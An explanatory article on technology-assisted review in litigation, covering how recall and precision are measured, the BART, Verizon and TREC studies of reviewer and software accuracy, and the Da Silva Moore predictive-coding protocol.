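# Technology-assisted review and the problem of reading records at scale

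## More records than people can read, and how a search is scored

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to decide which documents in a large collection are relevant, or to rank them by relevance, based on human judgments or instructions. It developed in litigation, where each side has to search its own files for evidence the other side has requested. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved it. Auditors face a similar problem with company accounts, as do AI developers with records of what their systems say and do.

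*Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) describes *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case against an advertising conglomerate in which the defence had about three million electronic documents to search. A lawyer who read one document a minute, eight hours a day, would finish in 6,250 working days, or roughly 25 years. The defence projected that human review would cost five dollars a document, which comes to $15 million for the full set.

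A large company's general ledger, the master record of its transactions, can be far larger than that. A retailer that takes a million payments a day must record 365 million a year, plus wages, rent, stock and the corrections that accountants enter by hand. An auditor has a matter of months to form an opinion on those accounts.

Chatbots produce more text than either. In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, 2.6 billion messages a day, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Reading them all would take about 900,000 people, each reading a message every ten seconds for eight hours a day. The number of messages is probably higher now, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports more than a billion across OpenAI's products.

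### Discovery in outline

Before trial in an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. The requesting party describes in writing what it wants. The producing party searches its own records and hands over the documents that are responsive, meaning that they fall within the request, unless they are privileged, as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer usually are. Documents include emails, text messages, spreadsheets, social media posts and scanned pages.

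This arrangement has the side that may have most to lose from a thorough search do the searching. The main formal safeguard is Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer for the producing party to certify its response with a signature. The certification covers less than a layperson might suppose. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that the lawyer had to certify the documents as "complete and correct", but Burns and Morton recount that the judge, Andrew Peck, held that those words apply only to the initial disclosures at the start of a case. The part of the rule that governs responses to requests includes proportionality, the principle that the effort and cost of a search should bear some relation to what is at stake.

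The requesting party sees only the documents the producing party hands over. Ordinarily, nobody outside the producing party looks at the documents it judged non-responsive.

When records were on paper, a lawyer could often go to the few filing cabinets likely to matter. Email folders are seldom organised well enough for that. Grossman and Cormack (2020), a lawyer and a computer scientist who did much of the early research on TAR, observe in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that reviewing every email of even one employee is typically not feasible. So the producing party thins the collection before anyone reads it. In keyword culling, the older method, software sets aside every document that contains none of the chosen search terms. The lawyers presume those documents are non-responsive, and people read the rest. TAR also thins the collection, but uses a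 prediction or judgment about each document instead of a word match. People usually then read what the software has selected. In some matters they hand over the selection without reading it, for instance when American antitrust agencies investigate a merger and the cost of reading everything outweighs the risk of giving away too much.

### One search, four numbers

The same few measures describe how well a search did, whatever the method. Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. A search returns 20,000 documents, and 8,000 of those are relevant.

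| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Discarded | 2,000 | 978,000 | 980,000 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a collection of 1 million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, and a search returns 20,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 8,000 out of 20,000, or 40 percent. Richness, also called prevalence, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 1 percent. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant, here 2,000 out of 980,000, or about 0.2 percent.

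Elusion is the number most likely to mislead. A lawyer could truthfully report that 99.8 percent of the discard pile is irrelevant even if it still held a fifth of the relevant documents. The pile looks clean mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a search that returns nothing. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, that search has an elusion of just 1 percent and an "accuracy", the share of all documents sorted correctly, of 99 percent. The search in the table found 8,000 relevant documents, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 98.6 percent.

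The same elusion can also occur with very different levels of recall. If the collection contained only 2,500 relevant documents instead of 10,000, and the search again returned 20,000 documents and missed 2,000 relevant ones, elusion would still be about 0.2 percent, but recall would drop from 80 percent to 20 percent. To interpret elusion, a reader has to multiply it by the size of the discard pile, which gives the number of relevant documents missed, and then compare that with the number found.

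A broader search tends to raise recall and lower precision, because it retrieves more of the relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. Lawyers in discovery generally care more about recall, because the stated aim is to find everything responsive, but very low precision also causes harm. In an American antitrust case over domestic air travel, one airline's production had a recall of 97 percent and a precision of 17 percent. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents handed over were responsive, and the other side had to find them among the rest.

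Some researchers fold the two measures into one, known as F1. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

The search in the table has an F1 of about 53 percent, below the ordinary average of 60, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall. A low F1 does not show which of the two is low, so on its own it is a poor guide to what went wrong.

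It also matters whether a recall figure covers the whole review or only one stage, because most reviews have several stages and each loses some relevant documents. Suppose keywords catch 70 percent of the relevant documents, the TAR software picks out 70 percent of those, and human reviewers correctly label 70 percent of what the software passes to them. The recall of the whole review is 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34 percent. With 85 percent at every stage it is 61 percent, and removing the keyword stage raises it to 72 percent. If the producing party reports only the software's recall, 85 percent in this last case, the figure is accurate but makes the result look better than it is. Grossman and Cormack therefore want every review measured end to end, counting human error as well as the software's.

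### Why recall is hard to know

The example gave the number of relevant documents at the outset, but in practice nobody knows it. Precision is fairly easy to check, because someone can read the 20,000 returned documents, or a random sample of them, and count the relevant ones. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many relevant documents are among the 980,000 that the search discarded, and the search was supposed to save people from reading those.

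The usual solution is a validation sample, a random sample that people read to estimate how well the search worked. When relevant documents are rare, chance alone can change the estimate a lot. A random sample of a thousand documents from the discard pile in the example would contain two relevant ones on average. A reviewer who drew one would estimate recall at 89 percent, and a reviewer who drew four would estimate it at 67 percent.

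The requesting party in a lawsuit can work out how much of what it received is useful, but it can't tell from those documents how many other useful ones exist. Grossman and Cormack report that searchers overestimate their own recall and often read high precision as a sign of high recall. A lawyer who finds nearly every document relevant will naturally feel that the search is going well, but the search terms may be so narrow that they catch only the obvious cases.

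A second difficulty would remain even if someone read all million documents, because relevance is a judgment. A request might ask for documents "concerning" the promotion of women at a firm, and careful lawyers will disagree about whether that includes an email complaining about one manager's temper. A second competent team can be expected to label relevant no more than about 70 percent of the documents that a first team did.

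Every recall figure therefore depends on who labeled the records. Researchers score a search against a set of labels they call the gold standard, whose infallibility Grossman and Cormack describe as a "convenient fiction". A search that perfectly reproduced one good lawyer's choices would still score only about 70 percent against another's. Lawyers have taken this finding to mean that 70 or 75 percent recall is a pass mark. Grossman and Cormack reject that interpretation because a recall figure is meaningless without knowing whose labels produced it and which stages of the review it covers.

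The easiest way to get a flattering score is to grade one's own work. Suppose a team labels a collection, then relabels 30 percent of the relevant documents as irrelevant and hands over the remaining relevant ones. Measured against the team's original labels, recall is 70 percent. Measured against an independent reader's labels, it would be 49 percent at most, because disagreement between readers adds to the effect of the missing documents. Grossman and Cormack propose drawing random samples from both the documents handed over and those left out, mixing them, and giving them to a reviewer who does not know which group each came from. In a lawsuit, the producing party would still normally choose that reviewer.

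These measures give every document equal weight. A lunch invitation that mentions the disputed contract counts as much as the memo in which an executive admits to the fraud. A critical item is a single record, or one of a handful, that would change the outcome of a case, an audit or a safety review. The search in the table had 80 percent recall and missed 2,000 relevant documents. That loss is slight if they repeat what the other 8,000 contain, but serious if they include the memo.

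### Software as the reader

Two kinds of software do most of this reading. A classifier sorts items into categories, typically after learning from examples that people have labelled. Spam filters are a familiar example, and OpenAI uses a classifier to sort ChatGPT messages into 53 categories (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then follow written instructions, so a lawyer can describe what counts as relevant instead of labelling examples.

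Language models also produce records that people may need to read. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. A transcript is the stored record of what an AI system was told, wrote and did. It may include a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A single long task can produce many pages of this reasoning.

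With so much text, people may stop reading the records and read only what software reports about them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80 percent of conversations with the chatbot. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read none of the messages and used automated tools to sort them, as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains. The finding therefore depends on how accurately the tools sorted the messages, and a sceptical economist cannot check it by reading the conversations.

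A machine reader is software that decides which records a person will see, or tells the person what the records say. A lawyer who receives 20,000 documents out of a million depends on one, and so does an auditor who looks only at the entries a program has flagged. In January 2021, Grossman and Cormack knew of no recognised body that set standards for such tools in litigation or certified them, and few of the companies selling them had tested their products rigorously. Each user therefore had to find some other reason to trust the tools, even when the user saw only the records the software had selected.

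## How much lawyers and keyword searches miss: the BART study and the TREC tests

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much keyword searches found and how much the lawyers thought they had found. The searches covered just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, from the defence files of a large corporate lawsuit. Blair and Maron do not name the case, but Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, identify it as litigation over a computerised San Francisco Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) train that failed to stop at the end of the line.

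The defence searched its files with STAIRS, an IBM program that stored the full text of every document and retrieved those containing a chosen word or combination of words. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries. The lawyers stipulated that the defence required at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request. They graded each batch of results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for further searches if they wanted them. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met the 75 percent target.

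Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79 percent and average recall was 20 percent. Only one search passed 75 percent recall, and the worst found under 3 percent of the relevant documents. The lawyers were astonished, because they had seen only the documents the searches returned, and about four in five of those were useful.

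To find what the lawyers had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that they hadn't come from their own searches. Sampling the whole collection was impractical because, for most requests, fewer than 2 percent of documents were relevant. Relevant documents outside the sampled parts went uncounted, so 20 percent is an upper limit on recall.

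### Why the keywords failed

The lawyers wanted everything about the accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several proper names. People who criticized what had happened tended to use that word, but those who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One letter referred to it as "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Other relevant documents were written before the accident, so they could not mention it.

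Searches for technical terms also missed relevant documents. Some documents used the key phrase "trap correction", but others called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and papers about tests in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that retrieved further relevant documents. Some relevant documents were missed because they misspelled "gauge" as "guage".

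Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added more words and required all of them to appear. Each added word lowers recall. Suppose a searcher has a 70 percent chance of thinking of a given word, and a relevant document has a 70 percent chance of containing it. A search on that word alone would find, on average, 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the relevant documents. If five such words must all appear, and the chances are independent, the figure falls to 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. Queries with four or five required terms were not uncommon in the test, although a paralegal could run many queries for one request.

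Salton (1986), a computer scientist whose early experiments had favoured automatic text search, disputed the conclusion that keyword searchers could not have done much better. He argued that they could have raised recall by broadening their queries or using the software's ranking features, and accepting lower precision. He was probably right, but the lawyers believed they already had the 75 percent recall they wanted, so they had no reason to pay for a broader search. Discovering that they were wrong took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

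### Rereading the Verizon documents

Reading every document avoids having to guess the right words. The question is whether people who read everything agree on what they have read.

Roitblat and colleagues tested this on an unusually large review. When the telephone company Verizon acquired its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents to assess the effect on competition. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers, Team A and Team B, each reread the same random sample of 5,000 documents without being told the original decisions.

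The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive. Team A marked 238 of those 488 and Team B marked 263, about half in each case. Both teams marked far more documents overall than the original lawyers, 1,209 for Team A and 1,438 for Team B.

Team A made the same decision as the original lawyers on 76 percent of documents, Team B on 72 percent, and the two teams matched each other on 70 percent. These rates make the reviewers look more consistent than they were, because most of the agreement was on non-responsive documents. A reviewer who marked every document non-responsive without opening it would have agreed with the original lawyers 90 percent of the time.

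Researchers therefore often use overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, which ignores the documents that both reviewers rejected:

Overlap = documents both reviewers marked relevant ÷ documents at least one of them marked relevant

Suppose one lawyer marks emails 1, 2, 3 and 4 as relevant and another marks 3, 4 and 5. They agree on two of the five emails that either marked, so the overlap is 40 percent. Emails that both reject don't count, so the overlap would still be 40 percent if they had also rejected a million others.

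Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated that for the Verizon documents, the overlap with the original lawyers was 16.3 percent for Team A and 15.8 percent for Team B, while the two teams' overlap with each other was 28.1 percent. Professional information analysts in a 1990s test had done better, at 42 to 49 percent, but even they agreed on less than half of the documents that either of two analysts thought relevant.

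Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, then decided how to label the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B had disagreed. He sided with Team A 796 times and with Team B 691 times. The final labels included 739 responsive documents that the original lawyers had rejected. At that rate, the full review would have left out more than 200,000 responsive documents, more than Verizon handed over.

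The settled labels also gave a second standard for scoring the same two teams:

| | Recall against the original review | Precision against the original review | Recall against the settled labels | Precision against the settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% |

The reviewers' decisions are the same in both halves of the table. The settled labels overstate both teams' accuracy, since they count every decision on which the teams agreed as correct, but the original review is not obviously a better standard. Few of its 225 lawyers knew the business issues or the strategy of the case in detail when they started, and their long hours almost certainly made them tired and careless. Roitblat and colleagues declined to say which documents were truly relevant.

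They also had two companies sort the collection with software. Scored against the original review, the two systems had recall of 46 and 53 percent, about the same as the human teams. Their precision, 27 and 29 percent, was somewhat better than the teams'. The researchers concluded that software was a reasonable substitute for a team of reviewers. Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison inconclusive because the software's advantage was small compared with the effect of changing the standard used for scoring.

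### The 2009 TREC test

A better comparison would test people and software on the same documents and requests, and judge them by the same standard. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offered a basis for one. Since 2006 it had run a Legal Track, in which teams tested search methods on mock lawsuits. The track grew out of a huge search of White House emails by Jason Baron, a government lawyer who found little research on which search methods worked best in legal cases.

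In 2009 the collection was 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Eleven teams worked on seven requests between them. For each request a senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, explained to the teams what counted as relevant and wrote guidelines for the human reviewers. Law students or professional reviewers then labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. A label stood unless a team appealed it, and the Topic Authority made the final decision on appeals.

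The organisers had hired no one to read the whole collection, so Grossman and Cormack treated the reviewers' first labels as a manual review, scored them against the final labels, and estimated how the same reviewers would have done on all 836,165 documents. They compared this estimate with the results of two teams. H5, a San Francisco company, wrote large numbers of narrow queries, each meant to catch a few documents with very few mistakes. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo searched for examples and used them to train software originally built to filter spam. The software scored the remaining documents, people read the highest-scoring ones, and the team used their decisions to train the software further.

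| Subject of request | Recall, software-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, software-assisted | Precision, manual | Share of collection people read, software-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% | 1.5% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
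| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% | 2.4% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 4.1% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% | 1.9% |

H5 handled the request about destroying documents, and Waterloo handled the other four. People read roughly one document in fifty, which clearly saved labour. Waterloo's four reviews took a total of 118 hours.

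The evidence on quality is more mixed than the averages suggest. Precision was significantly higher with software on four of the five requests. Recall was significantly higher with software on only two, and manual reviewers had slightly to moderately higher recall on two others. Grossman and Cormack accept that the average difference in recall was not statistically significant. The very low precision estimate for manual review also depends on extrapolation. The sample had proportionally fewer documents from the parts of the collection where relevant ones were rare, so each mistake there counted as many in the full estimate.

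Grossman and Cormack also examined why the professional reviewers had rejected 211 documents that both the software-assisted team and the Topic Authority had judged relevant. They classified 65 percent of the rejections as plain errors, 31 percent as misreadings of the guidelines, and only 4 percent as debatable. In one plain error, a reviewer rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11am, although the request was about destroying documents. The share of debatable cases among all disagreements may be higher, because Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves and looked only at documents on which the Topic Authority had sided with the software-assisted team.

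### Objections to the comparison

Judge Peck drew on the 2011 results when he approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore* in 2012, but critics have since challenged them. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, who include a litigator and an in-house lawyer at AT&T, argue in *Humans Against the Machines* (2021) that human review inflated the software teams' scores. A person at Waterloo did read every document the team submitted, but the 2011 article says so and claims only that people and software together can beat people alone. The objection therefore applies mainly to those who cited the article as proof that software needs no human check.

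*Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) is a rebuttal whose title quotes the article it attacks. Grossman and Cormack said their later research had already shown that human screening raises precision at the expense of recall, and they challenged their critics' experiment. The critics, Keeling and colleagues, had reported that human review after predictive coding raised precision by nearly 16 percentage points and lowered recall by less than 3. Keeling and colleagues then conceded an error and revised the gain to about 8 points and the loss to 3.4. In their sample of 1,602 documents, the reviewers removed 218, but subject experts judged 57 of those to be responsive. Both sides' figures now show that human review raises precision and lowers recall.

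The choice of teams is a more serious weakness. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven because they knew those two had done best, and one was Cormack's own. To correct for this, they multiplied the calculated probability of each difference arising by chance by eleven, and the significant results remained significant. This accounts for the possibility that one team out of eleven was lucky, but the study still compared the best software teams with ordinary reviewers rather than the best available ones.

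Better reviewers may have been easy to find. For *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement*, Webber (2012) had two high-school interns label documents for the request about document destruction. He compared their labels with the Topic Authority's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The interns scored 0.56 and 0.64 on a sample made up mostly of labels that teams had appealed, while the professional reviewers had scored 0.32 using the same guidelines. The two groups did not label the same set of documents, and there were only two interns, so this is suggestive at best. Webber did not take it as a defence of manual review. The interns agreed with each other no better with five pages of guidelines than with the request alone, and Webber suspected that lawyers may convey what they want to software through examples more easily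 than to other people through instructions.

Any mistake shared by a team and the reviewers also stayed in the answer key, because the teams chose which labels to appeal and had no reason to appeal one that matched their own. Appeals could change scores substantially. In the 2008 test, one team's appeals raised its recall by 47 percent, to 62 percent. Grossman and Cormack reply that shared mistakes benefit both sides equally, and that any reviewer error the teams failed to appeal counted as correct, which helped the manual side. They add that the reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams. These replies are reasonable, but one lawyer's opinion was still the final standard for each request.

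### Opinion or error

Grossman and Cormack's *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* attributes most inconsistency between reviewers to human error. If that error is mostly carelessness, a more careful reading could come close to a true answer. Other researchers think relevance is inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012).

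Asking the same person to judge a document twice helps separate carelessness from different ideas of relevance. Blair and Maron gave their lawyers some of the same documents several times without telling them, and the lawyers were almost perfectly consistent. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that a state archivist who judged records twice was less consistent, with overlaps between 60 and 81 percent. That is still far above the 32 percent it reports between an expert and a team of contract lawyers in a 2026 case. So a good reader can be fairly consistent, but another good reader may consistently apply a different idea of relevance. More care would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all.

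There is, then, no error-free human reading to score a machine against. The choice of reader affects a single recall figure more than it affects comparisons between search systems. Webber cites an earlier experiment in which replacing the assessors barely changed the ranking of the systems, with a correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. Such comparisons are reliable only if the assessors' quirks are unrelated to the differences between the systems. One of the two systems in the Verizon study had based its decisions partly on the labels Oot settled, so Roitblat and colleagues did not use those labels to compare the software with the human teams.

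## Da Silva Moore (2012) and how predictive coding works

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore*, apparently the first time a court had done so. In predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from those labels and scores the rest. Four months earlier, Peck had written in a trade magazine that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve the method before they tried it.

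Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL Group, alleging that MSL kept women in junior jobs, paid them less than men, and discriminated in dismissals and demotions during a reorganisation. As Peck (2012) recounts in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group*, MSL wanted software to rank about three million emails and its lawyers to review and hand over only the top 40,000. At $5 an email, that would cost $200,000. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked below that cutoff.

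Peck wrote that the two sides had agreed to use predictive coding and disputed only the details. The plaintiffs' consultant had told him that they did not oppose the technology. But the plaintiffs also added a paragraph to the final protocol objecting to the entire protocol, saying that Peck had largely rejected their version.

### The protocol step by step

MSL used Axcelerate, a program made by the company Recommind. Its lawyers began by reading 2,399 emails drawn at random from the whole collection. That number comes from a standard formula for estimating a share, such as the share of emails that are relevant, to within 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence:

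Sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence, 0.02 is the margin of error, and 0.5 is the share that requires the largest sample. Correcting for a collection of three million lowers the result slightly, to 2,399. The sample provided a baseline for calculating recall and precision, and its labels helped train the software. A margin of two percentage points is wide if only 1 percent of the emails are relevant.

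A random sample contains few relevant emails when relevant emails are rare, so MSL's lawyers also searched for some to include in the seed set, the first labelled documents used for training. They ran searches such as "promotion and Da Silva Moore" and labelled the top fifty results of each. They agreed to label another 4,000 emails found with keywords that the plaintiffs had chosen, and added documents from targeted searches for particular requests. Senior lawyers did this work and also tagged relevant emails by issue, such as pay, promotion or maternity. Reading every keyword match would have taken far longer, since the word "training" alone matched 165,208 emails.

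Axcelerate then scored every email from 0 to 100. The protocol called for seven rounds of training. In each round, MSL's lawyers would read at least 500 of the emails that the software had newly suggested, including all those it ranked as highly relevant, and correct its mistakes. The software would then rescore the whole collection. MSL could stop early if a round changed the number of emails predicted to be relevant by less than 5 percent and identified no new emails as "hot", or highly relevant. Peck warned that if the software was still "doing weird things" after seven rounds, he might order more.

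After the training, MSL's lawyers would read a second random sample of 2,399 emails, this time from those the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would have five days to object to the results, and the final review could not begin until the parties or the court had resolved any objection.

Before MSL handed anything over, people would do a final review of every email the software predicted to be relevant. The protocol set no cut-off score. If the software returned more than 40,000 emails, MSL could ask the court to limit the review. Peck thought a court could approve a cut-off only after the software had been trained, when the results would show where highly relevant emails gave way to marginal ones.

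MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers read for the samples, the seed set and the training rounds, along with the label each one received. The plaintiffs could dispute any label, including those on emails marked irrelevant.

### How a classifier scores an email

Peck did not go into the mathematics of Axcelerate, and companies' programs differ. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a typical design. Their software turns each document into a list of weighted word counts, known as tf-idf values. A word gets a high value if the document uses it often and few other documents contain it:

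Value = (1 + log of the word's count in the document) × log (all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

The software ignores very common words such as "the" and reduces words to their stems, so "promoted" and "promotion" count as the same word. It also adjusts for document length.

A linear model then gives each word a weight. To score a document, it multiplies each word's value by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Cormack and Grossman used a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear model that chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the relevant and irrelevant examples. By convention, the examples at the edges of the gap score +1 and −1.

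Suppose a collection contains 1,000 emails and a lawyer has labelled two of them. Email A is relevant and contains the words "maternity", "promotion" and "meeting". Email B is irrelevant and contains "lunch" and "meeting". Each word appears once per email, the logarithms are to base 10, and the example leaves out the adjustment for length.

| Word | Emails containing it | Value | Weight after two labels | Weight after three labels |
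|---|---|---|---|---|
| maternity | 10 | 2 | +0.67 | +0.73 |
| promotion | 100 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| bonus | 100 | 1 | 0 | +0.18 |
| lunch | 100 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| meeting | 500 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (constant) | | | −0.67 | −0.64 |

After two labels, "meeting" has a weight of zero because it appears in both emails, and "bonus" has a weight of zero because it appears in neither. The model then scores email C, which contains "maternity", "bonus" and "meeting":

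(2 × 0.67) + (1 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) − 0.67 = 0.67

That is a high score, so the lawyer reads email C and marks it relevant. Retraining the model on all three emails gives the weights in the last column. The word "bonus" now raises an email's score, and the score of an email containing only that word rises from −0.67 to about −0.45.

Nobody had to think of "bonus" as a search term. In the BART case, the paralegals would have had to guess that some engineers called the "trap correction" the "wire warp". A classifier can learn the second name from a relevant document that contains both. It may still miss a relevant document that shares few words with the labelled ones. This kind of model also ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "they promoted Tom over Anna" and "they promoted Anna over Tom".

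### The plaintiffs' objections

The plaintiffs asked the district judge, Andrew Carter, to overturn Peck's rulings. Their main complaint, in *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), was that the protocol had no standard for success. For example, if the lawyers found 20 relevant emails in the final sample of 2,399 rejected ones, that would imply about 25,000 missed emails in a discard pile of nearly three million, and the protocol did not specify whether that was acceptable.

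Peck thought it was too early to answer. He wrote that one "hot" email in the sample might require MSL to retrain the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter. He was right that a count of emails can't measure their importance, but his answer left the plaintiffs with no figure to hold MSL to.

The plaintiffs also argued that MSL had designed the training around its budget. MSL's side had conceded in court that there was "no science" behind the 5 percent stopping rule. The plaintiffs' expert said Recommind's own patent called for training to continue until the system got it right. The expert also read the patent as implying a review of 10 to 35 percent of the collection, or roughly 300,000 to 1 million emails. MSL replied that it had worked with Recommind on a modified procedure that was defensible and suited to the size of the case.

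Burns and Morton thought the most reasonable objection was that the software was a "black box" few lawyers understood. The plaintiffs pointed out that the experts who explained it to Peck had not testified under oath, and said he should have applied the federal rule on expert evidence. Peck answered that the rule governs evidence at trial, where whether an email is admissible depends on the email itself, not on how a lawyer found it. He had already written that he cared less about the science behind the software than about whether it achieved reasonably high recall and precision.

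The choice of training examples was a problem even for someone who understood the software. In a discrimination case the employer holds nearly all the evidence, and here the employer's lawyers were also labelling the seed set. If they marked damaging emails as irrelevant, the software would learn to reject similar ones. Peck had told MSL in December 2011 that it would have to show the plaintiffs its seed set, including the emails marked irrelevant. MSL agreed, which was one of his reasons for approving the protocol.

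The plaintiffs also argued that Peck's approval gave MSL's lawyers "cover" to certify a production without taking the steps needed to make it complete. Most of the three million emails would go unread. Peck rejected their reading of the certification rule and said that no lawyer with that many emails could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method. He also asked what an objecting party would use instead, since reading everything was too expensive and keyword searches often did badly.

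Carter upheld the rulings in April 2012. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. CCBJ, a magazine for corporate lawyers, quotes his remark that "there simply is no review tool that guarantees perfection". The law blog post *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that he called objections to the method's reliability speculative at that stage. He wrote that if the method failed, the court would not prevent the plaintiffs from receiving relevant information.

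The plaintiffs also asked Peck to step down, alleging improper ties to MSL's lawyers and the software company. He denied the allegations and refused in a 56-page opinion, according to Cullen LLP's *Judge Peck Denies Da Silva Moore Plaintiffs' Formal Request for Recusal* (2012). That November, Carter found no bias or appearance of bias, as the blog post *Da Silva Moore* reports.

Soon after Carter upheld the protocol, Peck paused MSL's production of electronic documents, with MSL's consent, until Carter decided whether the suit could cover other employees. The ruling that other courts later cited therefore established that a party could use predictive coding, but provided no evidence of how well the protocol worked.

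### Continuous active learning

In *Da Silva Moore* the training was to end before the final review began, so someone had to decide when the software had learned enough. Continuous active learning (CAL) avoids that decision by making the review itself the training. Cormack and Grossman set out a version that needs only one relevant document to start:

1. Find a relevant document, or write an artificial one from the wording of the request.
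2. Add 100 random documents to the training set and treat them temporarily as irrelevant.
3. Train the classifier and score every unread document.
4. Take the random documents out again, then have a person read and label the top-ranked documents. The first batch is a single document.
5. Add the new labels to the training set and make the next batch a tenth larger, rounding the increase up.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

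The classifier needs examples of both relevant and irrelevant documents, so the software adds a hundred random documents and treats them as irrelevant. If relevant documents are rare, nearly all of these labels will be correct. The software draws a new hundred for each round of training, so a mislabelled document is unlikely to distort the training for long. Small early batches let the classifier learn quickly, but retraining it after every document would take too much computing time in a large review.

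Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), had compared an earlier version of CAL, which started from 1,000 keyword results, with the two methods then common in legal software. In simple passive learning (SPL), lawyers select the training documents without help from the classifier, or the software draws them at random, as it did in the main SPL tests. In simple active learning (SAL), the reviewer labels the documents the classifier is least certain about. With both methods, training eventually stops, and people review the documents that the finished classifier ranks highest.

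The comparison used four requests from the 2009 TREC test and four real legal matters. The researchers simulated the reviewer with labels from earlier reviews, including the mistaken ones. They counted how many documents a person would have to read, for training and review combined, to find 75 percent of the relevant ones. The table gives these counts in thousands.

| Review | Richness | CAL | SAL, best training size | SAL, 5,000 training documents | SPL, best training size | SPL, 5,000 training documents |
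|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 7 | 56 | 331 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 12 | 26 | 29 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 99 | 331 |
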